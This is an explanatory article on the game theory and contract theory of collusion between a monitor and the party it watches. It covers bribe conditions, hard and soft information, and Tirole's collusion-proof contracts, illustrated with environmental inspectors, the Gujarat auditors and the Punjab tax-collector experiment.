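# Collusion between a monitor and the party it watches: when honest reporting is an equilibrium

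## The players, the order of moves and what counts as honest reporting

Many institutions depend on one person checking another. Tax auditors check a firm's books, building inspectors check wiring, foremen watch workers, and someone higher up acts on what they report. Collusion is a secret agreement between the checker and the checked to hide the truth from the person higher up. Economists study it with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, and with contract theory, the study of how to design rewards and penalties for people who know more than their employers. They mainly ask when a checker who cares only about their own payoff will tell the truth.

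In a simple example, an environmental agency wants to know whether a factory releases more pollution than its permit allows. The agency has nobody on site, so it sends an inspector. *Corruptible Law Enforcers* (Mookherjee and Png, 1995) studies a similar case to work out how to pay an inspector who might take bribes. In contract theory, the agency is the principal, which wants to hear of violations and sets the rewards and penalties. The inspector is the monitor, who observes and reports. The factory is the agent, which is being watched and may or may not commit a violation.

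The same three roles of principal, monitor and agent appear in many settings. Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, lists nine examples, among them the manager, the foreman and the worker; the army brass, the colonel and the regiment; and the economics profession, the Ph.D. adviser and the Ph.D. student. In most of them, the monitor is there because it knows something about the agent that the principal doesn't, and that knowledge also lets it cover for the agent.

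Monitors do cover for agents. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants used to choose and pay the private auditors who measured their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal standard when the true figures were typically higher. The auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, when the real share was 59 percent. This is evidence of false reporting on a large scale but doesn't establish bribery, since an auditor who wanted the same client next year had reason enough to please it. In the game below, the agency pays the monitor, so anything the factory gives the monitor has to be secret.

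### The order of moves

The game runs in six steps.

1. The principal fixes the monitor's reward, the penalties, and how often it will recheck the monitor's work.
2. The agent complies or commits a violation.
3. The monitor observes which of the two happened.
4. The monitor and the agent may strike a side agreement, a secret deal in which the agent gives the monitor something of value (the bribe) for hiding a violation.
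5. The monitor reports a violation or stays silent.
6. The principal may recheck. If it discovers a hidden violation, it penalises both of them.

The bribe can be a favour instead of cash. Tirole thought it usually is, because money leaves evidence. For example, workers can keep the shop quiet for their foreman by not striking, and defence contractors can hire the officials who once dealt with them. The calculation depends only on what the favour is worth.

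This setup makes three simplifying assumptions. First, the monitor sees the violation without effort or error. *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1996) makes the same assumption. It is useful because a monitor can fail its principal by not bothering to look, by hiding evidence together with the agent, or by framing the agent on its own, and collusion is easier to understand without the other two failures. Second, the principal has commitment, meaning that it can bind itself in advance to a policy, here the rate of rechecks. This is a generous assumption, since rechecking a factory that complies costs money and turns up nothing. Third, all three parties care only about average amounts of money, so a 10 percent chance of losing 200 counts the same as a certain loss of 20.

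Now the notation. The agent gains *b* from a violation and pays a penalty *k* if the monitor reports it. The monitor earns a reward *R* for a true report. If the monitor hides the violation instead, the principal finds out with probability *q*, and then the monitor loses *L* and the agent loses *D*. In the running example *b* = 40, *k* = 100, *R* = 20, *L* = 200 and *D* = 100. One can read these as thousands of dollars: the factory saves $40,000 by dumping waste it should have treated, and faces a $100,000 fine if the inspector reports it. The chance of discovery, *q*, varies. With *q* at 0.1 and no bribes, the possible outcomes are these:

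| What happens | Agent's expected payoff | Monitor's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Agent complies | 0 | 0 |
| Agent violates, monitor reports | *b* − *k* = −60 | *R* = 20 |
| Agent violates, monitor hides it | *b* − *qD* = 30 | −*qL* = −20 |

The monitor's ordinary salary is missing from the table because the monitor receives it in every row.

### Solving the game without side agreements

Suppose for now that step 4 doesn't exist, so the agent can't pay the monitor. Game theorists solve a game like this by backward induction. They work out what a self-interested player would do at the last decision, then move back one step, where the earlier player can foresee that choice and plan around it.

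The monitor makes the last decision, because the principal committed to *q* at the start and has no choice left at the recheck in step 6. Having seen a violation, the monitor can report it and receive *R*, or keep quiet, receive nothing and face an expected loss of *qL*. Keeping quiet therefore leaves it worse off by *R* + *qL*, which is 20 + 0.1 × 200 = 40 in the example, so it reports. It would report even if the principal never rechecked, because keeping quiet would still lose it the reward of 20.

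At the previous move, the agent anticipates this. A violation would bring in 40 and cost 100, a net loss of 60 compared with complying, so the agent complies.

At step 1, the principal needs only a penalty above *b* to deter the agent and a positive reward, however small, to make the monitor strictly prefer to report. The principal never pays the reward, because there are no violations to report. Tirole adds that if the principal can observe every transfer, a flat salary is enough, since a monitor whose income doesn't depend on its report has no reason to lie. With *R* and *qL* both at zero, however, the monitor is indifferent between lying and telling the truth, so honesty is only one of several possible outcomes unless the principal adds a token reward.

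Backward induction leads to a subgame perfect equilibrium, which is a stricter form of Nash equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, each player has a plan, and nobody can do better by changing only their own plan. A subgame perfect equilibrium requires this to hold from every point the game could reach, including points that nobody expects it to reach.

If *q* rises to 0.5, it is a Nash equilibrium for the monitor to plan to hide any violation and for the agent to comply. The agent can't gain by switching, because even a hidden violation would now net it 40 − 0.5 × 100 = −10. The monitor can't gain by switching either, because there is no violation to report or hide. But if a violation did occur, hiding it would lose the monitor 20 + 0.5 × 200 = 120 and gain it nothing, so subgame perfection rules out the monitor's plan.

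Some versions of the problem involve hidden information. For instance, a monitor may not know whether a colleague has already taken a bribe, and has to act on a belief about it. These versions use perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which Kofman and Lawarrée loosely define as one where every player's strategy is a best response to the others' and players update their beliefs using Bayes' rule. Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

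In the game without side agreements, honest reporting is the equilibrium. Honest reporting means that the monitor reports every violation it observes and accuses nobody falsely, because that is its best response and not out of conscience. The result is fragile because, as the table shows for *q* at 0.1, concealment would leave the monitor 40 worse off but the agent 90 better off. The rest of the theory is about how much of the result survives once the agent can pay the monitor.

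### Honest reporting and deterrence

Honest reporting is a different goal from deterrence, which means that the agent commits no violation. Either can occur without the other. For example, if dumping waste saves the factory 120 instead of 40, honest reporting does not deter it. The factory dumps, the inspector reports it, and the factory still keeps 20 after paying the penalty of 100.

*Corruption and optimal law enforcement* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2001) gives an example in which every monitor takes bribes and the state does nothing about it. The fine is $10,000 and offenders face an 11 percent chance of detection, so with honest monitors, anyone who would gain less than $1,100 from the offence obeys the law. With corrupt monitors, a detected offender pays a $7,000 bribe instead of the fine, so the expected cost of offending drops to $770. Innocent people also face a 3.3 percent chance of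 having to pay $7,000 to a monitor who threatens to frame them, which costs them $231 on average. Offending therefore costs only $539 more on average than obeying the law.

These numbers are invented to illustrate a formula, but the logic is sound. No monitor in the example reports an offence, yet people who would gain less than $539 from offending still obey the law, because having to pay a bribe acts as a penalty. Corruption dilutes deterrence, in the paper's terms, but does not necessarily eliminate it.

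A principal that receives no reports of violations cannot tell from that alone whether the factory is clean or the inspector has been bought. The regulator in Gujarat could learn little from the auditors' figure of 7 percent without the 59 percent to compare it with.

### Hard and soft information

So far the monitor has been able to lie only by saying nothing, which assumes that its information is hard. Baliga (1999), in *Monitoring and Collusion with "Soft" Information*, describes hard information as "verifiable but hideable", and Kessler (2000), in *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies*, defines it in nearly the same way, as evidence that the monitor can conceal but can't forge. For example, a sealed water sample that any laboratory could test again is hard information. The inspector can throw it away but can't produce a dirty sample from a clean pipe. Soft information is a report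 without proof, such as the inspector's word that the water looked wrong, so the monitor can report anything.

With hard information, the monitor can't accuse an innocent agent, so it can lie only by hiding a violation. With soft information, honest reporting fails in the game above even when nobody can pay a bribe. An inspector who visits a spotless factory can claim to have seen a violation and collect the reward of 20, the same reward that discourages hiding real violations. The penalty *L* doesn't deter this lie, because it applies only to concealment. Baliga raises the same problem about a contract designed for hard information, noting that if the information were soft, a monitor who had seen nothing would claim to have seen something and take the money.

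Information isn't necessarily hard just because it comes from instruments or is recorded as figures. Baliga cites a 1959 study by Melville Dalton of an industrial plant where chemists sampled the solution in a series of vats every day and reported that it matched the laboratory ideal at all points, when it was about three times the ideal strength and ten degrees too hot. Kofman and Lawarrée consider an intermediate case, in which a monitor can falsify evidence only with the agent's help. The two can therefore falsify evidence together, but the monitor can't frame the agent. The running example uses hard information, so the only danger is concealment.

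### Where the theory came from

Mathematicians were analysing inspection before economists took much interest in corrupt inspectors. Strulovici's *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* (2021) cites work on inspection games from the 1960s, including a RAND memorandum by Melvin Dresher on arms control agreements. The main concern in that early work was that monitors would shirk. For corruption, Strulovici cites Becker and Stigler's *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (1974). According to Polinsky and Shavell, Becker and Stigler considered two remedies for bribery: paying enforcers rewards, and making them post bonds, money they would forfeit if they were dishonest. In the notation above, a reward is *R* and a forfeited bond is part of *L*.

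Accounting researchers studied the problem through auditors, who work for a firm's owner but deal every day with the manager whose books they review. Rick Antle modeled the auditor as a player with its own interests in a 1982 paper and again in *Auditor Independence* (1984). Baliga counts the 1982 paper among the first models with a principal, a monitor and an agent. A later paper, *Maintaining Auditor Independence*, returned to Antle's model and found a simple mechanism the owner could use to prevent collusion.

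Most contract theory of the time assumed that monitors report honestly. Kofman and Lawarrée complain that economists had generally treated the monitor as a "third arm" of the principal, a measuring device with no will of its own. For example, Mookherjee (2009), in *Incentives in Hierarchies*, describes a 1978 model by Guillermo Calvo and Stanislaw Wellisz in which supervisors have to be motivated to work hard at supervising, and may themselves need supervisors, but honestly report whatever they find.

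Mookherjee dates the literature on collusion between supervisors and the people they supervise from Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986), the journal version of the 1985 working paper. Tirole changed the older models by letting the monitor and the agent form a coalition, held together by transfers that the principal can't see. Forming that coalition is step 4 of the game, the step left out of the solution above.

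## When concealment pays both sides

With rechecks at 10 percent, the inspector who hides a violation gives up an expected 40 and the factory saves 90. If the factory can pay the inspector, any bribe between 40 and 90 leaves both of them better off than an honest report would.

The general version starts at the moment when the monitor has just seen a violation. The agent already has its gain *b*, so *b* has no effect on what happens next. A monitor who reports earns *R*. A monitor who stays silent gets the bribe and faces an expected loss of *qL*, so it won't accept less than *R* + *qL*. The agent loses *k* if the monitor reports, and loses the bribe plus an expected *qD* if the monitor stays silent, so it won't pay more than *k* − *qD*. Some bribe suits both of them exactly when *k* − *qD* is greater than *R* + *qL*, or, rearranged, when

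*k* > *R* + *q*(*L* + *D*).

Honest reporting therefore requires *R* + *q*(*L* + *D*) ≥ *k*. When the two sides of this inequality are equal, nobody gains from a bribe, and economists usually assume that no bribe is paid.

The reason is easier to see with the payoffs side by side, again with *q* at 0.1 and before any bribe:

| After a violation | Monitor | Agent | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor reports | *R* = 20 | −*k* = −100 | −80 |
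| Monitor hides it | −*qL* = −20 | −*qD* = −10 | −30 |

Without a bribe, the monitor prefers to report and the agent prefers silence. A bribe moves money between them but leaves their total, in the last column, unchanged, so if they can pay each other freely, they will choose the row with the better total. Here they save 50 by hiding the violation. This saving, *k* − *R* − *q*(*L* + *D*), is the joint gain from concealment.

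The penalties *L* and *D* affect whether the factory and the inspector collude only through their sum. Moving 50 of penalty from the inspector to the factory does not change the outcome, because the factory was already paying for the inspector's risk through the bribe.

Polinsky and Shavell derive the same condition for a police officer and an offender. In their model, bribery occurs when the sum of the expected fines for bribery is less than the fine for the offence minus the officer's reward. They also assume that the officer must give back any bribe the authorities uncover. This raises the smallest bribe the officer would take and the largest the offender would pay by the same factor, so it makes bribes larger but doesn't affect whether they happen.

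### Three regions

The condition determines whether a violation stays hidden. The agent's decision to commit one depends on the size of the bribe, and therefore on how the agent and monitor bargain.

Suppose the agent makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. It offers the least the monitor will accept, *R* + *qL*, and also faces its own expected penalty, *qD*. A hidden violation therefore costs the agent *R* + *q*(*L* + *D*), which is 20 + 300*q* in the running example. The agent gains 40 from the violation, so violating is profitable only if *q* is below 0.067. The monitor will hide a violation as long as the agent's total cost is less than the penalty of 100, which holds for *q* below 0.267.

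| *q* | Smallest bribe the monitor accepts | Largest bribe the agent would pay | Joint gain | Agent's payoff from violating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 100 | 80 | 20 | Violation, hidden |
| 0.05 | 30 | 95 | 65 | 5 | Violation, hidden |
| 0.1 | 40 | 90 | 50 | −10 | No violation, but the monitor would hide one |
| 0.2 | 60 | 80 | 20 | −40 | No violation, but the monitor would hide one |
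| 0.3 | 80 | 70 | −10 | −60 | No violation, and the monitor would report one |

When the probability of a recheck is below 0.067, the factory dumps its waste and the inspector keeps quiet. At 0.05, for example, the factory pays a bribe of 30, expects to lose 5 to rechecks, and comes out 5 ahead. The inspector takes the 30, expects to lose 10, and ends up with 20, the same as for an honest report.

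When the probability of a recheck is between 0.067 and 0.267, the inspector would still take a bribe to hide a violation, but the factory does not commit one because covering it up would cost more than the violation brings in. The agency therefore deters violations even though the inspector would not report them honestly. If the agency cares only about pollution, it needs to recheck about 7 percent of the time instead of 27 percent, provided it can keep rechecking when it finds nothing.

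The bargain depends on *b* staying at 40. Suppose *q* is 0.2 and the price of treating waste rises, so that dumping now saves the factory 90. A hidden violation costs 20 + 300 × 0.2 = 80, so the factory starts dumping and bribing, but the agency still receives no reports. If *q* were 0.3, the factory would start dumping only if it saved more than 100, and the inspector would then report it.

### Who gets the gain

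If the monitor makes the offer instead, it demands the most the agent will pay, *k* − *qD*. The agent also expects to lose *qD* to rechecks, so its total expected cost is *k*, the same as if the monitor had reported it. In the example, a violation now costs the factory 100 at every value of *q*. Dumping would leave it 60 worse off, so it complies even if the agency never rechecks.

The threshold at 0.067 has disappeared, and the one at 0.267 is unchanged. An inspector who can set the bribe is just as corrupt as one who accepts whatever the factory offers, but deters violations as well as an honest inspector would.

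Most bargaining falls somewhere in between. If the monitor gets a share *s* of the joint gain, a hidden violation costs the agent

*sk* + (1 − *s*)[*R* + *q*(*L* + *D*)].

This is a weighted average of the official penalty and the lowest price at which the two could hide the violation. Polinsky and Shavell use the same formula and suggest reading *s* as the chance that the enforcer makes the single take-it-or-leave-it demand. With no rechecks, the running example gives 100*s* + 20(1 − *s*), which exceeds 40 when *s* is above a quarter. So if the factory must give up more than a quarter of the joint gain, it won't dump, even though the inspector would certainly hide it.

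How the monitor and the agent split the gain from hiding a violation can't affect whether the monitor hides it, because both do better with any share of a positive gain than with none. The split does affect deterrence, because the agent considers the bribe before deciding whether to commit the violation. A principal can't easily use this, since it would have to know how the two split money in secret.

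### How bribes dilute a penalty

Polinsky and Shavell start with a state that pays no rewards (*R* = 0) and never looks for bribes (*q* = 0). The joint gain is then the whole fine, so every detected offender pays a bribe.

If the bribe is half the fine, the state can restore the intended penalty by doubling the fine, provided offenders can pay it. Raising a $10,000 fine to $20,000, for example, would raise the bribe to $10,000, the amount the state originally wanted offenders to pay. In the model, the state has no room to do this. A high fine with few inspectors deters as well as a low fine with many and costs less to run, so a state that minimises its costs will already have set the fine equal to everything the offender owns. Real fines are usually well below that, partly because people dislike risk, so raising a $100 fine to $200 could make up for the bribe.

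They then add measures against bribery to the numerical example from the previous section, where corruption meant that only people who would gain less than $539 from the offence obeyed the law. The best policy they find is to detect 10 percent of bribes, fine each party $10,000 for a detected bribe, pay enforcers $638 for each offender they report, and catch 12 percent of offenders instead of 11 percent. Offenders who are caught still pay bribes under this policy, now of $7,546. Stopping bribery would take a reward of $8,000, the $10,000 fine for the offence minus the $2,000 in expected penalties for bribery. A reward that large would tempt enforcers to accuse innocent people.

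The policy nevertheless raises the figure from $539 to $935. Of that increase, $231 comes from ending threats to frame innocent people. The rest comes from slightly better detection and from making bribery more expensive for offenders. They bear their own expected penalty and also have to compensate the enforcer for the risk and the lost reward. Penalising bribery can therefore be worth the expense even if it doesn't prevent any bribes.

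Small bribes weaken deterrence more than large ones, because an offender who can get off for a small bribe has little reason to obey the law. The state therefore gains more from making enforcers report when bribes are small. When Polinsky and Shavell cut the enforcers' share of the gain from 70 to 30 percent, which lowers the bribe, and also give enforcers fewer chances to frame someone, the best reward rises to $9,600, enough to eliminate bribery.

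These results assume that enforcers catch a given share of offenders whether or not they expect bribes. Mookherjee and Png also accounted for the inspector's effort, and found that raising the penalty for corruption can increase pollution. A likely reason is that bribes give the inspector a reason to look for violations. They still concluded that bribery is an inefficient way to motivate an inspector and that society should eliminate it.

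### Why a harsher penalty can undermine reporting

The condition for honest reporting implies that raising *R*, *L*, *D* or *q* makes collusion harder, and raising *k* makes it easier.

In the running example with *q* at 0.3, the factory would pay at most 70 for silence and the inspector wants at least 80, so the inspector reports. If the agency doubles the fine to 200, the factory would pay up to 170. The inspector still wants only 80, so he takes the bribe. To restore honest reporting at the new fine, the agency would have to recheck 60 percent of the time.

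Becker and Stigler pointed out in 1974 that someone facing a $10,000 fine would spend up to $10,000 to avoid it, including by bribing the police. Kofman and Lawarrée (1993), in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, found the same effect in a model of shareholders, an auditor and a manager. Raising the manager's punishment raises the bribe the manager can offer the auditor, and so the cost of preventing collusion.

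In the basic game, a harsher penalty doesn't lead to more violations. When the factory makes the offer, violating costs it 100 before the fine doubles and 110 afterwards. Raising the fine above 110 adds nothing to that cost, because the factory never pays the fine. If the inspector gets a share *s* of the joint gain, each extra dollar of fine adds *s* dollars to the cost of violating. The agency stops receiving reports and wastes much of the increase, but it keeps the deterrence it already had.

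*Maximal Fines and Corruption* (Abatemarco, Cascavilla and colleagues, 2023) makes the stronger claim that higher fines can increase crime. In its model, an official can hide part of an offence, but hiding more becomes increasingly costly. The bribe is always half of the unpaid fine, so a higher fine means a bigger bribe, which leads the official to hide a larger share of the offence. For some parameter values, crime falls as the fine increases up to a certain point, then rises.

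The fixed rate for bribes seems to matter here. Suppose dumping saves the factory 120, *q* is 0.3, and bribes are always half the fine. With a fine of 150, the bribe would be 75. The inspector wants at least 80 and would report, so the factory would have to pay the full 150 and doesn't dump. With a fine of 170, the bribe is 85 and the inspector accepts. The factory then pays 85 plus an expected 30 from rechecks, or 115 in total, so it dumps. But if the two split the joint gain equally, dumping would cost the factory 130 at the lower fine and 140 at the higher one, so it would comply both times. An earlier model by Bowles and Garoupa did let the criminal and the official bargain. As Abatemarco and colleagues describe it, higher fines increased crime in that model only when a third party, such as the police department, also bore a cost from corruption.

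The same researchers tested their prediction on 158 students. Each student played an entrepreneur who could illegally dump up to 100 tons of waste, and answered one questionnaire in which corruption was possible and another in which it wasn't. As the fine rose, 58 percent dumped steadily less. Another 28 percent stopped reducing their dumping, or dumped more, once the fine passed some level. The experiment is weak evidence about corruption in practice because chance took the place of the official, so it tested only how would-be polluters respond to given odds. The stakes were also small, since only one randomly chosen student was paid.

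Outside the laboratory, Frontier Myanmar's *Traffic police on the take* reports that corruption rose in Russia after the country sharply increased penalties for road users from 2008. One would expect a rise, though a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes.

A principal has two ways to deal with this. It can increase *R*, *L* and *D* along with *k*. Doubling all four leaves the threshold for *q* unchanged, but inspectors may not have enough money to pay a doubled *L*. The alternative is to keep the stakes low. Laffont and Tirole, in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, argue that when an industry might capture its regulator, organisations respond by reducing what the industry stands to gain or lose from regulation. A smaller *k* leaves less to spend on bribes, but *k* must stay above *b* to deter anyone.

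### Costly bribes and poor agents

So far, we have assumed that a dollar from the factory is worth a dollar to the inspector. This is often unrealistic, because the inspector may have to launder the money, spend it slowly to avoid attention, or accept a favour it would never have bought.

Suppose each dollar the agent spends is worth only *t* dollars to the monitor. The monitor then takes a bribe only if *t*(*k* − *qD*) is greater than *R* + *qL*. With *t* at one half, the threshold for honest reporting in the running example falls from 0.267 to 0.12, so the agency needs less than half as much rechecking. If the factory makes the offer, it must spend 40 + 400*q* on the bribe and expects to lose another 100*q*. It breaks even on dumping if the agency never rechecks, and loses money otherwise.

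With costly transfers, *L* and *D* are no longer interchangeable. The factory has to spend two dollars to compensate the inspector for each dollar of expected penalty, so a penalty on the inspector does twice as much to prevent collusion as the same penalty on the factory. But a defence contractor with a vacancy to fill might give an official a job that is worth far more to the official than it costs the company. In that case *t* is above 1, and concealment is easier than the basic condition implies.

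Sometimes the agent doesn't have enough money to bribe the monitor. Suppose reporting would cost the factory its licence, a loss it values at 100, but it has only 50 in cash. The inspector wants 20 + 200*q* to hide the violation, so it reports once *q* is above 0.15. Between 0.15 and 0.267, hiding the violation would still save the two money overall, but the factory can't pay the inspector enough.

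A factory that owns only 50 can't pay a fine of 100. The threshold is again 0.15, but for a slightly different reason. After paying the bribe, the factory has little left to pay a fine with, so the penalty *D* no longer discourages it, and it will pay up to everything it owns to avoid a report. Polinsky and Shavell avoid this complication by assuming that the authorities reverse the bribe before they collect any fines.

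The monitor and the agent may not reach a deal even when they would jointly gain from it. An agent that doesn't know what the monitor earns, perhaps because the principal sets wages at random, may offer too little. And neither can go to court if the other breaks the agreement.

### Higher rewards for tax collectors in Punjab

The condition implies that raising *R* should produce more honest reports from some monitors and bigger bribes for the others. Suppose two violations have already happened, one with a 5 percent chance of discovery and one with a 20 percent chance. With *R* at 20, the monitor hides both. Raising *R* to 50 increases the minimum bribe for the first violation from 30 to 60, and the agent pays it. For the second, the monitor now wants 90 but the agent will pay only 80, so the monitor reports it.

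Khan, Khwaja and Olken, in *Tax Farming Redux*, tested this with the property-tax department of Punjab, Pakistan. In each tax district, a team of three officials decides how much every property owes. Bills depend on details that are easy to misreport. For example, the tax on a rented home is ten times the tax on an owner-occupied one, so a landlord has good reason to bribe the inspector to record the home as owner-occupied.

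The model applies the joint-gain condition to each rupee of tax that an owner and a collector hide. The owner saves one rupee. The collector forgoes a reward of *r* rupees, and both bear other costs, such as the risk of punishment or a dislike of dishonesty. They collude if *r* and these other costs add up to less than one rupee.

The researchers and the provincial government used a public lottery to assign 218 of the 482 circles to performance pay over two years. One scheme paid teams only for revenue, giving them 20 to 40 percent of what they collected above a benchmark based on past years. A second adjusted this payment for accurate assessments and taxpayer satisfaction. In a third, a committee of senior officials awarded bonuses. Many of the tax officials were able to double their salaries.

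By the end of the second year, revenue had grown by about 41 percent in the circles with performance pay and 28 percent in the others. The pure revenue scheme did best, leaving collections about 14 percent higher than they would have been without it.

Almost all the extra money came from a few properties. Collectors added or revalued an average of 97 properties in the control circles, and 83 more in circles with performance pay. Most of the 83 were new to the tax rolls, but just over half of the newly listed properties were built before 2011, and about a third had stood for more than five years when the experiment began, which suggests that the collectors already knew about them and had kept quiet. Owners of revalued properties paid much more tax, and on average the official valuations of these properties matched the researchers' own.

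For the typical property, tax payments didn't change but bribes went up. Owners in circles with performance pay estimated that the going bribe for a property like theirs was about 594 rupees (roughly $6), or 32 percent, higher, and they also said that bribes were more frequent. Owners of revalued properties did not report this increase.

The condition predicts this split, which is hard to explain by effort alone. Collectors who were only working harder would have no reason to demand larger bribes, and the collectors didn't report working longer hours. The condition also helps explain why so few properties switched. If a team earns 30 percent of each additional rupee, the reward changes the outcome only where the other costs of collusion were already at least 70 percent of the tax hidden.

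The evidence on bribes is weaker than the evidence on revenue. The 32 percent increase is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level, and the difference in bribes between revalued and typical properties isn't significant even at that level. Because few people would answer questions about their own bribes, the surveyors asked what an owner of a similar property would pay. Some respondents may have given the typical bribe among owners who bribe, while others averaged over all owners. The simplest version of the model also predicts that bribes fall to zero once collusion ends, but they didn't.

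The condition also doesn't explain why the collectors concentrated on valuable properties, especially rented commercial buildings. It applies to each rupee of tax, so it should apply equally to a shop and a mansion. Khan and colleagues suggest that commercial owners may find bribery more costly, and that collectors may prefer to upset a few owners rather than many. The experiment provides little evidence about deterrence, because owners owed the tax regardless of what the collectors did.

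In the second year, the government's extra revenue from the pure revenue scheme exceeded the cost of the bonuses by somewhere between 35 and 51 percent, even though most owners paid the same tax as before and reported paying larger bribes.

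## Contracts that prevent collusion, and when prevention costs too much

The joint-gain condition implies that a reward of one rupee for every extra rupee of tax would have made every collector in Punjab honest, but it would have left the government with none of the extra revenue. Prevention looks much cheaper in the running example. With no rechecks, the agency can stop every bribe by raising the inspector's reward from 20 to 100, the size of the fine. The factory then complies, so the agency never pays the reward.

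The reward is no longer free when damaging evidence turns up even though nobody did anything wrong. Tirole's 1986 model includes this possibility. Luck alone determines whether the agent's task is easy or hard, and concealment means hiding that it was easy.

### Tirole's four states

Suppose a company pays a workshop to make parts and employs an engineer to inspect the workshop's machines. The workshop's output is θ + *e*, where θ is its productivity and *e* is its effort. Good machines raise θ, so the workshop needs less effort to produce the same output. The workshop knows how good its machines are, but the company sees only the output, so it can't tell whether high output comes from good machines or hard work.

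The engineer sometimes obtains proof of the machines' condition, such as a test record, and sometimes finds nothing. The engineer can hide the proof but can't forge it, and the workshop knows what the engineer has found. That gives four states:

1. The machines are bad, and the engineer has proof.
2. The machines are bad, and the engineer has no proof.
3. The machines are good, and the engineer has no proof.
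4. The machines are good, and the engineer has proof.

The running example doesn't include luck, so this model needs its own numbers. Let θ be 100 with bad machines and 120 with good ones, and let the four states be equally likely. An effort of *e* costs the workshop *e*²/200 thousand dollars. One more unit of effort adds 1 to output and costs about *e*/100, so the efficient effort is 100, which costs the workshop 50.

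In Tirole's model, the agent dislikes risk and signs the contract before learning its productivity. The arithmetic is easier if we assume instead that the agent is risk-neutral but quits whenever its pay doesn't compensate for its effort. The temptation to collude is much the same under either assumption.

### The contract for an honest monitor

If the engineer is honest, or the company can see every payment between the engineer and the workshop, a flat wage for the engineer is enough. The company can then use the engineer's proof as if it had inspected the machines itself. When there is proof, it demands the output that an effort of 100 would produce and pays 50.

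Without proof, the workshop can pass off good machines as bad ones. If the company asked for 200 from bad machines and paid 50, a workshop with good machines could produce 200 with an effort of 80, which costs 32, and keep the remaining 18. To get the full 220 from good machines, the company has to let the workshop keep the same 18. Economists call this money an information rent, because the workshop earns it by knowing something the company doesn't.

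The company can reduce the rent by asking for less output when the machines are bad. If it asks for 180 and pays 32, pretending the machines are bad is worth only 14. The company loses some output when they really are bad, and with these numbers 180 is the best compromise.

| State | Output | Workshop's wage | Workshop's payoff after effort | Company's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Bad machines, proof | 200 | 50 | 0 | 150 |
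| 2. Bad machines, no proof | 180 | 32 | 0 | 148 |
| 3. Good machines, no proof | 220 | 64 | 14 | 156 |
| 4. Good machines, proof | 220 | 50 | 0 | 170 |

The contract breaks down when the engineer can prove that the machines are good. The workshop gets nothing beyond its costs if the company sees the proof, and 14 if it doesn't. An engineer on a flat wage loses nothing by hiding the proof, so the engineer and the workshop would both accept any bribe up to 14. In the notation of the basic game, *k* is 14 and *R* and *q* are zero.

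### The coalition constraints

Write *S* for the monitor's pay and *U* for the agent's payoff after effort, with the number of the state as a subscript. As in the basic game, the monitor and the agent care about their total, so they have no reason to misreport if three conditions hold:

*S*₄ + *U*₄ ≥ *S*₃ + *U*₃

*S*₃ + *U*₃ ≥ *S*₂ + *U*₂ + *g*

*S*₁ + *U*₁ ≥ *S*₂ + *U*₂

Here *g* is the effort cost that a workshop with good machines saves by producing only what the company expects from bad ones. These are the coalition constraints. A constraint binds if it holds with equality and the principal could do better without it.

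The first constraint requires that a pair with proof of good machines do at least as well by revealing it as by hiding it. It binds because the rent lets the pair gain from hiding the proof, and the company pays them no more than it must to offset that gain.

The second constraint, which also binds, is that a pair with good machines and no proof can't gain by pretending the machines are bad. The workshop could try this alone, so even the contract for an honest engineer had to guard against it. With collusion possible, the company also has to make sure the engineer doesn't earn more when output is low, because otherwise the engineer would pay the workshop to slack off.

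The third constraint, which covers proof that the machines are bad, doesn't bind. This proof helps the workshop by explaining its low output, so neither the workshop nor the monitor wants to hide it.

The simplest way to prevent collusion is to keep the old contract and pay the engineer a bonus of 14 for proving that the machines are good. The company's profit in that state falls from 170 to 156, and its average profit over the four states falls from 156 to 152.5. The company can do slightly better by changing the output targets. It now pays the rent twice as often, to the workshop when there is no proof and to the engineer when there is, so it has more reason to keep the rent small. The best target for bad machines when there is no proof falls from 180 to 160, and the rent falls to 10.

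| State | Output | Workshop's wage | Engineer's bonus | Company's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Bad machines, proof | 200 | 50 | 0 | 150 |
| 2. Bad machines, no proof | 160 | 18 | 0 | 142 |
| 3. Good machines, no proof | 220 | 60 | 0 | 160 |
| 4. Good machines, proof | 220 | 50 | 10 | 160 |

The average profit is now 153. Without an engineer it would be 152, so a corruptible engineer is worth 1 to the company and an honest one is worth 4, before counting the engineer's ordinary salary. Almost all of this difference arises because the company must pay a corruptible engineer as much to report evidence that the machines are good as the workshop would pay to hide it.

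The bonus can be smaller if a bribe is worth less to the monitor than it costs the party paying it. Suzuki (2011), in *A Three-Tier Agency Model with Collusive Auditing*, analyzes a similar risk-neutral version, in which the monitor's reward only has to match the bribe's value to the monitor. If each dollar from the workshop is worth 50 cents to the engineer, the best contract in the example has a rent of 12 and a bonus of 6, and the average profit rises to about 154.4.

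Suzuki also shows that the effect on output depends on what the principal can commit to. In the main version, the principal commits to a single target for low-productivity agents, whether or not there is proof, and hiring a monitor brings that target closer to the efficient level. But once the principal has proof, it would rather demand the efficient output. If it can't commit not to, the target for low-productivity agents when there is no proof ends up further from the efficient level than it would be without a monitor. Likewise, in the example, that target falls from 180 without an engineer to 160 with a corruptible one.

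### The equivalence principle

The repaired contract is collusion-proof, meaning that no side agreement would benefit both the engineer and the workshop. Preventing bribes costs money, but in Tirole's model the company can't do better by allowing some of them. Under the model's equivalence principle, the principal loses nothing by using only collusion-proof contracts.

The argument replaces the bribe with official payments that leave each party no better or worse off. If the agency never rechecks, the fine is 100, the reward is 20, and the inspector and factory split their gain from concealment equally, then after a violation the factory pays the inspector a bribe of 60 and the agency gets nothing. If the agency instead sets both the fine and the reward at 60, the factory still pays 60, the inspector still gets 60, and the agency still ends up with nothing. But the factory and inspector no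 longer have a joint gain from concealment, so a bribe is pointless and the inspector reports.

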